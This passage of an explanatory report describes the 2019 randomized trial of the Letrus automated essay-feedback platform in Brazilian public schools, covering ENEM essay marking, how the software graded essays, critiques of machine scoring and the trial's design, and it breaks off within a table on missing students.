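# The randomized trial of the Letrus AI essay-feedback tool in 178 Brazilian public schools

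## The exam essay, the gap between public and private schools, and how to read a school trial

In 2019 three economists at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in São Paulo, Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flávio Riva, ran a randomized trial of essay-marking software in 178 public schools in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The software came from Letrus, a Brazilian company whose online platform scores and comments on practice essays for the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), the national exam at the end of secondary school that universities use for admission. The state's education department, Sedu, chose the schools, and a lottery decided which of them got the platform. In 55 schools, final-year students received a score and comments from the software alone (the AI-only version). In another 55, paid human graders set the final score about three days later (the AI-plus-graders version). The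 remaining 68, the control schools, did not get the platform. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), the research network that supported the trial, reports that both versions raised essay scores by about 0.09 standard deviations, or some 16 points out of 1,000. Sedu later bought the AI-only version for the state's final-year students. On 5 November 2026, the website ICTworks praised the trial as an example of testing before buying and contrasted it with the Gates Foundation's new spending on AI in schools.

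### The essay and its five competencies

ENEM is a voluntary exam taken over two days. Candidates answer 180 multiple-choice questions, 45 in each of four areas (languages, human sciences, natural sciences and mathematics), and write one essay by hand. About 5 million people took it in 2019, including some 70% of Brazil's final-year students, according to the November 2020 version of Ferman, Lima and Riva's working paper, *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*. Universities use the results to select students, as do the federal programmes for university places (Sisu), scholarships (Prouni) and student loans (Fies). Crítica's *Cartilha reúne orientações para a redação do Enem 2026* (2026) lists these programmes as the main routes into Brazilian higher education.

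The essay topic is always a social problem, and a few short texts, charts or cartoons introduce it. In 2019 the topic was the democratization of access to cinema in Brazil. Candidates read about an 1895 film showing and Lumière's doubts that cinema had a future as mass entertainment, then a definition of cinema by the French philosopher Edgar Morin. They also had a text on how Brazilian cinemas are concentrated in large cities and a chart of film viewing at home and in theatres. In November 2026 the topic was the value of the public health system as a universal right, as Brasil Escola's *Enem 2026* (2026) reported on the day.

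Candidates can write up to 30 lines. A successful essay usually has an introductory paragraph, two paragraphs arguing a point of view, and a closing policy proposal for the problem. Graders award up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a maximum of 1,000.

| Competency | What graders look for | Group in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal written Portuguese | Spelling, agreement, punctuation, word choice, a register unlike everyday speech | Syntactic |
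| 2. Understanding the topic | Keeping to the topic and the argumentative form, and applying knowledge from other fields | Analytic |
| 3. Building the argument | Selecting, ordering and interpreting facts and opinions in defence of a point of view | Analytic |
| 4. Cohesion | Conjunctions, prepositions and other links within and between paragraphs | Syntactic |
| 5. Policy proposal | A measure against the problem that respects human rights | Policy proposal |

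Graders mark each competency from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. For the first competency, Inep's *A Redação do Enem* (2025), the candidates' guide from the federal institute that runs the exam, reserves 200 points for excellent command of the written language, with errors only as an exception. A text with middling command and some errors earns 120, and one with precarious command earns 40. For full marks on the fifth competency, a candidate must name an action, who will carry it out, by what means and to what effect, and add some detail. An essay on cinema might propose that city governments (the agent) show free films (the action) in school halls at weekends (the means) so that families far from a cinema can see them (the effect).

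The last column of the table shows how Ferman and colleagues, not the exam authority, sorted the five competencies into three groups. They included the grouping in the plan they registered for the trial and describe it as their own reading of the criteria. The 2018 scores give it some support: marks on the two syntactic competencies had a correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together), and marks on the two analytic ones 0.94. The grouping matters for the trial because software can count spelling mistakes and connectives fairly easily, but judging an argument or a proposal requires some understanding of what the student means. Paid human graders should therefore have had the most to add on competencies 2, 3 and 5.

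### Official marking, then and now

Under the official notice for the 2026 exam (Inep, 2026), two graders mark each essay independently, and the final mark is the average of their totals. If the totals differ by more than 100 points, or the marks on any one competency by more than 80, a third grader reads the essay. Suppose the first two give 600 and 720, and the third gives 740. The third mark is close to the second and far from the first, so Inep discards the 600 and averages the other two, which gives the candidate 730. If the third grader disagrees with both, a panel of three marks the essay again, and its mark replaces the others. Some essays get zero regardless of quality, including those that abandon the topic or the argumentative form and those with seven or fewer handwritten lines.

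Graders hold degrees in language-related subjects and work on scanned copies of the handwritten pages. At the time of the trial, they were trained in a two-day course. *Automated Essay Scoring for Brazilian Portuguese* (Barbosa and Mauá, 2026) reports that each grader marks 100 to 200 essays a day over 20 days. It also reports how far two expert graders agreed on 385 practice essays in the ENEM format, using quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.45 on cohesion, 0.64 on the policy proposal and 0.69 on the total. They were grading for a research project, so the figures do not carry over directly to the official marking, but they suggest how much a single mark depends on who gave it.

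When one of the two graders changes the score for one competency by one step, the candidate's final mark changes by 20 points. The effect of the Letrus platform was about 16 points, too small for a student to notice in their own result or for a teacher to detect in one class's marks.

The rules had hardly changed by 2026. *Redação no Enem 2018* (2018), the official guide from the year before the trial, has the same thresholds of 100 and 80 points, and each of the five competencies is still worth 200. Inep has changed its advice to candidates, however. The 2026 guide explains more fully how proposing a measure differs from merely observing that a problem exists, according to Bahia Notícias' *Cartilha da redação do Enem 2026 é divulgada*. The 2025 and 2026 guides also warn against what Inep calls "pocket repertoire", memorised references that fit any topic. One of Inep's examples is an essay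 that opens with Thomas More's *Utopia* only to remark that Brazil is not like that.

It is harder to tell whether graders have become stricter. After the 2025 exam, students and teachers told the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo that essay marks seemed lower. Inep denied changing the criteria and suggested that more candidates were relying on ready-made models. Either way, an essay marked 700 in 2019 may not be quite comparable to one marked 700 in 2025.

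The exam has more uses now than it did at the time of the trial. Since 2025, it has again served as a certificate of secondary schooling for adults who reach the minimum scores, and in 2026 the government is using it for the first time to assess the quality of secondary education. Under the 2026 rules, Inep also automatically registers final-year public-school students who miss the deadline. State education departments therefore have more reason than in 2019 to care about their students' average score, and the group of students included in that average may also be changing.

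### Where public-school students fall behind

Ferman and colleagues compared private and public schools on each part of ENEM, using the results of all final-year students who sat the exam in 2018. The private-school advantage was 13% to 21% on the multiple-choice tests and 43% on the essay. (They describe the essay gap as "more than three orders of magnitude" above the gap in the multiple-choice Portuguese test, evidently meaning three times.) The essay accounted for 39% of the total difference between the two groups, compared with 21% for mathematics and 12% for the multiple-choice language test. An even split across the five scores would have been 20% each.

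Within the essay, the private-school advantage was smallest on the syntactic competencies, the most mechanical part of the task, at 23% to 30%. This was similar to the advantage in mathematics. It was roughly 50% on the analytic competencies and 80% on the policy proposal. The last figure is surprising at first, because the policy proposal is the most formulaic part of the essay and a teacher can explain its required elements in one lesson. One possible explanation is that many public-school students had little practice in finishing an essay to the exam's specification, but the comparison cannot establish this. Private-school students also differ from public-school students in family income, parents' education and much else, and the 2018 figures combine these differences with the effects of the schools themselves.

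Practice is still the part that a school can change, but marking essays takes a lot of time. Reading forty essays at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours. Barbosa and Mauá describe secondary schools where classes have 30 to 50 students and staff have few hours to review essays, so feedback comes late. According to J-PAL, students in the trial's control schools, which carried on as usual, wrote an average of 4.9 practice essays for ENEM and received individual comments on 3.4 of them.

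Ferman and colleagues thought that some teachers might lack the training, as well as the time, to give good advice on an argumentative essay. Software that takes over routine marking frees time, but it does less for a teacher who is unsure what makes an argument convincing. An expert human grader could help with that. The researchers tested an AI-only version alongside one that added human graders, partly to find out whether the lack of time or the lack of training mattered more.

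### How to read a trial of whole schools

If Sedu had given every school the platform and compared average ENEM scores before and after, it could not have separated the platform's effect from a nationwide change in scores. Brazil's average essay score rose from 645 in 2023 to 660 in 2024, according to Correio Braziliense's *Apenas 12 notas mil na redação do Enem* (2025). That 15-point rise is almost exactly the size of the Letrus effect. Only 12 candidates got full marks in 2024, the fewest in a decade, which specialists attributed to stricter marking. A state that bought essay software at the end of 2023 might have credited it with the national rise in the average.

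Random assignment deals with this. A school with an ambitious head teacher was no more likely to get the platform than any other school of its kind, and schools with and without it faced the same essay topic and the same pool of graders in the same year. The economists randomized whole schools rather than individual students because a teacher who has the platform for half a class will probably change lessons for the other half too, which shrinks the measured difference between them. They criticise two earlier studies of similar software on this ground. Randomizing by school reduces statistical precision, since the lottery had only 178 schools to assign, even though about 19,000 students took part.

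The **standard deviation** measures how widely scores spread around their average. In this sample, one standard deviation of the ENEM essay is about 176 points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is 0.09 × 176, or about 16 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the ranking past three or four of every hundred candidates. Researchers use this unit to compare results across tests with different scales.

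What the economists estimated is the **intention-to-treat effect**, the average difference made by being offered the platform, counting the students who never used it. If four in five students use a tool and each gains 20 points, the intention-to-treat effect is 16. Counting only the users would give a larger number and a worse comparison, since students who complete every practice essay are probably keener than those who do not, and keener students score higher anyway. The diluted figure is also the relevant one for a state government, which can buy access for every student but cannot make them all write. In simplified form, the calculation was:

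score = τ₁ × (AI-plus-graders school) + τ₂ × (AI-only school) + controls + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the student's school belongs to that group and 0 otherwise. Students in control schools have zeros in both, so τ₁ and τ₂ are the average gains, relative to the control schools, from being offered each version. The control variables include the school's earlier ENEM results and, where the data allowed, the student's own earlier test scores and family background. The lottery had already made the groups comparable, so these variables mainly reduce noise.

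Any such estimate would have been slightly different if the lottery had assigned schools differently. The **standard error** measures how much it would typically vary, and a 95% **confidence interval** extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For example, a hypothetical estimate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03 has an interval from 0.04 to 0.16. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. An interval from −0.04 to 0.16 would be consistent with both a small harm and a respectable gain, so it would not prove that there was no effect. Similarly, similar estimates for the two versions of the platform are good evidence of equal effects only if the interval around their difference is narrow.

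Students in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so a hundred essays from one school carry less information than a hundred essays from a hundred schools. Standard errors have to account for this when the lottery is among schools. Ferman and colleagues calculated theirs over 33 small sets of similar schools, within which the lottery had taken place. Treating each school as a separate unit would have made the results look more precise than they were. They also checked the results by having a computer redraw the lottery 1,000 times and counting how often an imaginary assignment produced a difference as large as the real one. That proportion is a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the platform had no effect.

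**Correction for multiple tests** is necessary because the more outcomes a trial tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. Two versions of the platform and three groups of skills make six tests. If nothing worked and the six were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%. The economists used a method that the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979. It multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. If the smallest is 0.01, it becomes 0.06 and no longer passes. The correction has to count every test that was run, so a researcher who ran twenty and reported six would be correcting for too few. Ferman and colleagues had deposited their main hypotheses and outcomes in the American Economic Association's public registry, where readers can compare them with what the paper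 reports.

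## 2015 to 2018: how the Letrus software graded essays

Luis Junqueira, a Portuguese teacher, founded Letrus because marking took up so much of teachers' time. His co-founder, Thiago Rached, told the Inter-American Development Bank that the hours of marking discouraged teachers from setting the exercises that would most improve their students' writing. Marking on paper also made it hard to track each student's progress. Letrus dates from 2015, according to LatamList, a news site on Latin American start-ups. According to an undated profile by Unreasonable Group, probably from 2018, it had reached 40 public and 60 private schools and over 12,000 students. The 110 trial schools that received the platform in 2019 had about 12,000 students, according to J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students' writing skills*, so Letrus may have doubled its users in a year.

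Before the trial, Letrus mainly sold a combination of software and human marking. In the trial's public registry entry, *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve Writing?*, Riva, Ferman and Lima (2018) call this version the standard treatment and the AI-only version the alternative. Sedu later bought the AI-only version for the whole state.

### How software predicts a grade

Automated writing evaluation predicts the score a human would give an essay and picks comments to go with it. It first turns the text into numbers, called features. Some features describe grammar, such as the number of spelling mistakes. Others describe vocabulary and meaning, such as how many words the essay shares with the texts that introduce the topic. Still others describe structure, such as the use of phrases that usually open a conclusion.

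*Avaliação da escrita mediada por plataforma digital*, an article in the linguistics journal Revista da Abralin, lists the features that Letrus showed to students in the city of Campo Grande in 2021, two years after the trial. The software counted words, sentences, spelling mistakes, connectives and informal expressions. It counted paragraphs by how often the student had pressed Enter. For the policy proposal, it searched for words naming people or bodies who could act, and for phrases that typically introduce a measure, such as "it is essential that there be" or "it is up to the government to". Such phrases are easy to find, but they don't show whether the proposed measure would do anything about the problem.

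The next step is training. Developers collect essays that people have already marked, and a learning algorithm looks for the combination of features that best reproduces those marks. In a very simple system, the result for the first competency, formal written Portuguese, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

predicted mark = 170 − 5 × spelling mistakes − 8 × informal expressions

An essay with six spelling mistakes and two informal expressions would get 170 − 30 − 16 = 124, which rounds to 120, the nearest mark on the ENEM scale. The algorithm sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance how many points to deduct for a spelling mistake. If the graders who marked the training essays deducted few points for informal language, the software will too. The same procedure, with different weights, gives a mark for each of the other competencies.

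Letrus had a bank of ready-made comments for each competency and level of performance. Once the software had predicted a mark, it picked a comment at random from those written for that mark. The choice depended on the mark and not on what the student had argued, so two students with 120 on building the argument could have received each other's comment.

For the platform's grading system, Ferman and colleagues cite work from 2018 on ENEM essays. Its developers tried two approaches. One used a large number of hand-designed features. The other was a neural network with two recurrent layers, which process a text word by word while carrying information forward from earlier words. The network learned useful patterns from marked essays during training, so it didn't need a list of features. The hand-designed features gave better predictions on the first four competencies. The network did better on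 the fifth, the policy proposal, which was also the hardest to grade accurately. In 2026, Barbosa and Mauá still included a method with 72 features in a comparison with newer language models.

On the total score, the best model of 2018 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.752 with human marks (1 would be perfect agreement). That was a respectable result for Portuguese. A year earlier, two researchers had reached only 0.42 with 19 features and 1,840 essays from an education website, though on different texts. The 0.752 doesn't show that the software was better than a person, even though Barbosa and Mauá's two expert graders reached 0.69 with each other, because those experts marked other essays and kappa depends on how widely the marks in a sample vary.

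The other reported figure, a root mean squared error of 100 points on the 1,000-point scale, is easier to interpret. It is a typical distance between the predicted and the human total, with large misses counting more heavily than small ones. If the misses followed a bell curve around zero, about a third of the predictions would have been more than 100 points from the human mark. In the official exam, a difference of that size between two graders brings in a third. Some of the error comes from variation in human grading, since another person might have marked the same essay differently. Even so, a score this imprecise would be a poor basis for university admission. The imprecision matters less in a practice exercise, where a student who gets 560 instead of 640 only has a less accurate idea of where they stand. The software used in Espírito Santo's classrooms in 2019 may also have performed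 differently from the 2018 model.

### One student, two versions

Hunger in Brazil was one of the five practice topics for final-year students in Espírito Santo in 2019. Letrus set the topics and the periods for writing, and teachers decided how to fit the exercise into Portuguese lessons. Students typed their essays on a platform that Letrus designed for slow internet connections. It saved their text every few moments so that they wouldn't lose their work if the power went out or the computer froze.

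When a student submits her essay, the platform immediately shows her a set of counts next to goals for a top-scoring essay. She might learn that she has written 250 words, made nine spelling mistakes, used three colloquial expressions and not said who would carry out her proposal. By 2021, according to *Avaliação da escrita mediada por plataforma digital*, Letrus took such goals from the averages of essays with full marks, and the goal for length was about 370 words. The software also checks for plagiarism and directs her to Letrus's study materials. A bar with five levels shows roughly how good the essay is.

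All of this is the same in both versions. The bar reflects the software's predicted score but doesn't show the number. If the five levels divided the scale evenly, students with predicted scores of 610 and 790 would see the same bar. Riva and colleagues call the bar a "noisy signal" of achievement.

In an AI-only school, the student then sees the predicted score and a comment from the bank on each competency. She finishes the exercise in one sitting and can read the comments while she still remembers what she was trying to write.

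In an AI-plus-graders school, the platform withheld the score from the student and sent her essay to a grader. The grader saw the essay and the same counts as the student, but not the predicted score, which might have influenced the marking. The grader marked each competency on the exam's scale, and the platform then suggested a comment, again chosen at random from those suited to that mark. The grader could annotate passages in colours representing the competencies, and had to write a general comment before returning the essay. The process took three working days on average, and the student received a text message when her result was ready. Letrus paid its graders 3.50 reais (about US$0.85) per essay.

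The human graders therefore also worked partly from ready-made comments, but they added their own judgement of the marks, notes on specific passages and a general comment on the essay. This makes the contrast between the two versions narrower than one between a machine's advice and a teacher's. A grader who annotated heavily could tell a student that her second paragraph contradicted her first, for example, which no comment bank could do. A grader who accepted the suggestions and wrote a short closing remark would have added little. The pay, which came to 21 reais an hour at ten minutes an essay, did not encourage graders to spend longer on each one.

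Letrus wanted to know how the software would do alone for two reasons. First, graders were paid a total of 17.50 reais for each student who wrote all five essays, and a larger programme would also have had to recruit and supervise more graders. Second, students had to wait for their final mark, and Letrus knew that a significant share never came back to the platform to see it, so the most careful part of the service was wasted on them. Quick comments of lower quality might do more good than better ones that students don't open.

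Teachers had much the same screens in both versions. While a class was writing, they could see who had logged in, started and finished. The platform also showed the most common grammar mistakes as they occurred, so a teacher could stop and explain a point that many students were getting wrong. Afterwards, teachers could open each student's marked essay or download the results as a spreadsheet. They could use the scores for school grades or ignore them.

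The critics in Revista da Abralin found this freedom limited in practice. On the 2021 platform, teachers could change the marks and comments, but they had to choose from the company's topics and introductory texts. Letrus also supplied slides and lesson suggestions based on a class's results. The critics argue that a teacher with many students and little time will tend to accept what the platform offers. Their article is based on public demonstrations and their own experience of the platform, and they did not observe how teachers in general behaved.

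### Is the software only counting words?

Machine grading was controversial before Letrus existed. In 2012 Mark Shermis of the University of Akron and Ben Hamner compared nine vendors' grading programs with human graders and concluded that the programs did about as well. Newspapers and trade publications covered the result widely. The following spring, a group of academics launched the Human Readers petition against machine scoring. Education Week (2013) reported that the petition was aimed in part at two groups of American states that were designing new school tests. Teaching and Learning in Higher Ed (2013) noted that machine scoring drew much of its support because it costs far less than hiring and training people to read essays.

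*Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment* (Sassi and Gere, 2014) reprints the petition's text. The petition's central claim is that computers cannot read, and so cannot judge whether an argument is convincing, whether the evidence is adequate or whether a statement is true. The signatories say that programs instead score surface features, miss many errors, flag errors that are not there, and treat minority and second-language students unfairly. They also accuse testing companies of blocking independent research.

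Most of the petition concerns tests that decide a person's future. That part doesn't apply to ENEM, which people mark, or to Letrus, whose software was used for practice. But the petition also asks schools to stop buying machine-scoring services for the classroom, and teachers to stop letting machine scores shape their lessons. Both requests apply directly to what Sedu was about to try.

Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-known critic of machine grading, argues in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), a reprint of an earlier paper, that the Akron comparison favoured the machines. Half of its eight sets of essays tested whether students had understood a text, not how well they wrote. The study also compared human graders with each other but compared the programs with an official score, which in four sets was the higher of two human marks.

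Perelman gives the example of an essay that deserves 3.4 but must receive a whole-number score. Two graders might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. If these are equally likely, the graders agree half the time. The official score is 4 whenever they differ, so it is 4 in three of the four cases, and a program that always answers 4 agrees with it 75% of the time. The program looks more reliable than the graders only because it rounds up. Any figure for agreement between software and people, including the 0.752 for ENEM essays, depends on how the human score was determined.

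A second objection, which would hold even if the agreement were perfect, is that students can learn to produce the features a computer measures without writing better essays. Ellis Batten Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a grader cares about from the measurable stand-in a computer uses for it, such as rare words for good word choice. With 32 such features, his program reached a correlation of 0.65 with the average human mark on 276 school essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares these stand-ins to the bookshelves in a stranger's house. A wall of books suggests that the owner reads a lot, but anyone can buy books by the metre. Similarly, long essays with rare words tend to be good until students learn to produce length and rare words for their own sake.

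Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program that turns up to three keywords into several hundred words of grammatical-looking nonsense. Four grading programs gave its essays high scores. Perelman then submitted 38 of them to a practice version of the American graduate admissions test, which used a program called e-rater for grading. Sixteen got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit. No student would write such an essay in an exam, and Perelman does not suggest otherwise, but the experiment showed that meaning played no part in the score.

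These programs graded English, so Perelman's results do not show how Letrus would have scored nonsense in Portuguese. Students also have less to gain from padding under ENEM's 30-line limit. But the counts on the student's screen are similar stand-ins for writing quality. The article in Revista da Abralin gives the example of a student who may add connectives because the platform asks for a certain number, whether or not the argument needs them. Letrus's advisers told teachers that missing a goal did not automatically lower the score, but the display marked each goal red or green.

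People can notice this kind of writing. Perelman cites a case from Brooklyn College, where graders found a batch of essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Software also has more trouble than people do penalising memorised passages. E-rater scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did, on a six-point scale, and researchers at the company that makes it suggested that text memorised in coaching schools might be part of the reason. Inep warns against much the same habit, which it calls "pocket repertoire". A tool that rewarded it during practice could leave a student worse prepared for the human graders in November.

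### The economists' reply

Ferman and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot interpret what a student means. But they argue that the dispute has focused on the wrong comparison, which is whether the software marks like a teacher. Schools use it alongside teachers, so in their view the relevant question is whether students learn more when teachers have it.

Their argument comes from research on automation and jobs. Computers take over routine tasks, which can be written down as rules, and people spend more of their time on the rest. If a teacher spends ten minutes on each essay, four of them on spelling, agreement and missing connectives, software that handles those points would free two hours and forty minutes over forty essays. The teacher could use that time to talk to students about their arguments, so marks for argument could rise even though the software cannot judge arguments.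 This idea appears in the title of the later version of the working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2021).

The reply works only if someone other than the software measures the learning. If students using a grading program improve only on that program's own scores, they may just have learned what it rewards. Ferman and colleagues make this criticism of two earlier experiments, from 2008 and 2018, whose main outcomes came from the automated systems. The ENEM essay avoids this problem because the official graders neither used the platform nor knew which students had. But official graders work quickly and follow fixed criteria, so a student who has learned the expected form of a proposal may gain points without becoming a better writer in general.

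The software's effect also depends on how teachers use it, and the economists saw several ways it could fail. Teachers might not understand or trust an automatic score, or might see it as a threat, and avoid the platform. Or they might leave all the marking to it and discuss fewer essays with their students than before. In schools with few computers, an exercise on the platform could take so long that students wrote less. The economists expected the platform to raise scores but could not rule out harm, and they had no firm view on which version would do better.

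## 2019: how the trial was designed and carried out

Ferman, Lima and Riva (2018), in *The Impacts of Automated Essay Scoring on Writing Skills*, planned a trial with about 15,000 students in 150 schools, divided into three groups of 50. They registered the plan with the American Economic Association on 28 December 2018, about three months before they learned which schools would take part. Besides the enem essay, the planned main outcomes were who sat the exam, marks on its multiple-choice tests, results in the state's own tests, separate writing samples, university admission and progress, and later employment and earnings.

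Such a long list of outcomes weakens a registration, because researchers can still emphasize whichever one turns out well. According to the change log in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), the economists fixed this on 28 August 2019, while the trial was running. They named a single main outcome, the ENEM essay score, and left university and employment for later papers. They also raised the number of schools to 178. Students had been using the platform for months by then but had not yet written the essays that would decide the result, so the economists could not have picked the outcome by looking at the scores.

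Riva and colleagues last edited the entry on 9 December 2019, after the exam, and kept the same main outcome. They release their full analysis plan only on request, so most readers rely on the working paper for details such as the choice of control variables.

### The pilot and the partners

Before the trial, the economists ran a small pilot of the AI-only version, with two writing tasks, during the last two months of the 2018 school year. They mainly wanted to see whether students would keep using a platform without human graders. Five of the pilot schools later joined the trial and kept their existing random assignment, whether to a version of the platform or to the control group. Sedu, Letrus and the economists agreed on this because a school that lost the platform after two months might have complained, and other schools might then have realised that an experiment was under way.

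J-PAL selected the project for funding in 2018. Its grant description, *The Impacts of Automated Essay Scoring on Writing Skills*, gives the cost of human graders as a reason for testing separately what they add. The grant money came from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and paid for collecting data from students and teachers and for marking the state-run essay. The Lemann Foundation, a Brazilian education charity, supported the platform's introduction in schools. Oppen Social surveyed teachers by telephone. CAEd, a testing centre at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, wrote and marked the state-run essay.

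Letrus helped design the trial and supplied the records of who used the platform, but it had no part in marking either of the essays used to measure the results. The economists declared no relevant financial interests. Ethics committees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Fundação Getulio Vargas approved the research.

According to J-PAL, the prospect of a rigorous test also helped persuade the state government to try the platform. Officials had limited money for education and wanted to know that they would be spending it on something effective.

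### Which schools took part

Sedu sent the economists its list of schools in March 2019. Sedu had compiled the list using a 2017 survey of how ready schools were to adopt online technology, so the 178 schools were not a random sample of the state's schools.

Between February and April, all the trial schools, including the control schools, also received notebook computers. There were 8,000 in total, an average of 45 per school, or one for every two or three final-year students. If only the schools with Letrus had received computers, any higher scores there could have been due to the new equipment. The school year starts in February, but Sedu delayed the programme's launch until April so that every school would have its notebooks first.

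This arrangement makes the comparison between groups fair, but it means the trial measured only what the software adds in schools that already have enough computers. A state whose schools lack them would have to buy computers as well as Letrus licences.

Ferman and colleagues compared the trial schools with all 276 state schools in Espírito Santo that had secondary classes:

| | All state schools with secondary classes | Trial schools |
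|---|---|---|
| Broadband internet | 80% | 93% |
| Average number of classrooms | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| Average number of employees | 47 | 73 |
| Average ENEM essay score, 2018 | 457 | 476 |
| Average mark for the policy proposal, 2018 (out of 200) | 63 | 66 |

The trial schools were larger and better connected, and their students wrote slightly better essays. These schools made up 68% of the state's urban public schools and taught about 84% of the students in such schools, so the sample is a good guide to the typical urban student in Espírito Santo. The students' marks for the policy proposal were low, which left them much room to improve on that competency.

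Only one rural school took part, and it is unclear how many the trial left out. In the November 2020 version, Ferman and colleagues put rural schools at about 7% of the state's schools in the text but at 19% in an appendix table. The 19% does not look like a typing error, because the standard deviation printed beneath it matches that figure. Yet the 68% coverage of urban schools fits the lower figure better, because the 177 urban schools in the trial would be 69% of all urban ones if 7% of the 276 schools were rural, and 79% if 19% were. The two percentages may come from different counts of schools. With either figure, the trial gives almost no evidence about rural schools, and little about schools with poor internet access, even though Letrus designed its platform to work on slow connections.

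### The lottery

The economists sorted the schools into 33 sets, or strata, and a computer randomly assigned schools to groups within each stratum. They divided the schools in each of the state's 11 administrative regions by average ENEM essay score in 2017, since the 2018 scores were not yet out. In a region with twelve schools, for example, they could split the schools at the median into a stronger six and a weaker six and hold a separate draw for each half. This prevented all the region's strongest schools from landing in the same group by chance. Six schools where nobody had taken ENEM in 2017 formed one stratum, and the five pilot schools formed another.

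The sets ranged from two to eight schools. A set of two schools could not include all three groups, so the smallest sets contributed to only some of the comparisons between groups.

Letrus could supply human graders to at most 55 schools in 2019, so each version went to 55 schools and the remaining 68 were controls. It makes sense for the control group to be the largest, because the economists compared both versions with it.

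The economists expected a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the platform raised essay scores by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 18 points. This requires a standard error of at most about 0.036, which is the effect divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). They first made the calculation with the state's 2017 language scores and got the same 0.1 when they repeated it in August 2019 with ENEM essay scores from 2018. They hoped to detect somewhat smaller effects in practice, because the state-run essay would give them more data.

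They also gave 0.1 standard deviations as the smallest difference between the two versions that they could expect to detect. This is about as large as the effect they were looking for from the platform as a whole, so the trial could show whether human graders doubled the benefit but could easily miss a modest improvement. If graders had added 0.05 standard deviations, or 9 points, a trial with a standard error of 0.036 would have detected it less than a third of the time.

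### Two essays instead of one

The official ENEM essay was the obvious measure of success, since universities use it and its graders had no connection with the trial. The economists also arranged for final-year students across the trial schools to write a second essay in the same format on 18 October, about two weeks before ENEM. Sedu included it in the state's standardized exam and presented it to schools as "Writing Day", without mentioning an experiment. To make students take it seriously, Sedu told teachers to make the mark worth 8% of the final Portuguese grade.

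The topic was the construction of a national Brazilian identity for the Portuguese language. Students read one text on how speech shapes a nation's identity and another in which a Brazilian linguist argued that Brazilian Portuguese should count as a separate language from European Portuguese. They also received examples of differences between the two and a short argument that knowing how to write is part of a citizen's duties.

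Ferman and colleagues added the extra essay partly because they feared that Inep, which had lost some of its leadership after a change in national politics, might not release the ENEM data to researchers. They also wanted to control the topic of at least one essay, in case ENEM set something that students had just practised on the platform. The last of the five practice topics, art and culture for social transformation, was close to the ENEM topic a few weeks later, access to cinema, so students with the platform might have had a few useful examples ready. The extra essay, run by the state, was on language and identity and offered no such advantage.

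The ENEM data had other weaknesses. They contain no names, so the economists could see which school a student came from but could not look up the student's earlier test results. They could do so for the state-run essay, which makes the estimate more precise. ENEM is also voluntary. If the platform encouraged hesitant students to sign up, the exam-takers from schools using it would include more weak writers, and those schools would look worse than they were. The economists decided in advance that if the groups differed in how many students were missing from one of the two essays, and combining the essays made the result less certain, they would rely mainly on the essay with fewer problems.

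As it turned out, they combined the two. The full version of the regression is:

Yᵢₛₑ = τ₁Gₛ + τ₂Aₛ + X′ᵢₛₑΠ + εᵢₛₑ

Y is the score of student i from school s on essay e, where e is either the ENEM essay or the state-run one. G and A mark the AI-plus-graders and AI-only schools, and τ₁ and τ₂ are again the effects of offering each version. X stands for the control variables, Π for their weights in the regression, and ε for everything else that affects a score. A student who wrote both essays appears twice. The economists had 29,359 scores, roughly half from each essay.

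The control variables include the set in which the school's lottery took place, the school's average ENEM essay score in 2018, and the student's sex, age, family income, and parents' education and work. For the state-run essay, they also include the student's marks in Portuguese and mathematics from April 2019.

To compare the two versions with each other, the economists ran a separate regression on the 110 schools that had the platform:

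Yᵢₛₑ = τ_ΔGₛ + X̃′ᵢₛₑΓ + νᵢₛₑ

Here τ_Δ is the extra effect of the human graders, and Γ and ν correspond to Π and ε above. The controls X̃ now include the software's score for the student's first practice essay. The main regression could not include this score because control students did not have one. It is a fair control here because students in both versions wrote that essay before they received any feedback, when their experiences had not yet differed. The economists could match this score only to the state-run essays.

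### Did the groups stay comparable?

Sedu told schools on 11 April that they would get the platform. Students sat a state test on 16 April, and training for the platform began after that, so the scores measure how participating students were performing just before the programme started.

In Portuguese, students in the AI-plus-graders schools scored 0.074 standard deviations below those in the control schools, while students in the AI-only schools scored 0.011 above. In mathematics, both groups were about 0.06 below. The previous year's students in both groups had also done slightly worse on the ENEM essay than those in the control schools. None of these gaps was statistically significant, and a lottery among 178 schools will always produce some. Still, a gap of 0.07 matters in a trial meant to detect an effect of about 0.1. Most of the gaps disadvantaged the schools with the platform, so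 a raw comparison would probably have made Letrus look slightly worse than it was. The control variables partly correct for this.

Missing students were a more serious threat. If weak writers in the platform schools had become discouraged and stayed at home on the day of the exam, the average would have risen without anyone learning more. The April list had 19,516 students, and the economists checked how many of them were missing from each source of data. The last two columns give the difference from the control schools in percentage points:

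| Source of data | Missing in control schools | AI-only version | AI-plus-graders version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run essay | 22% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
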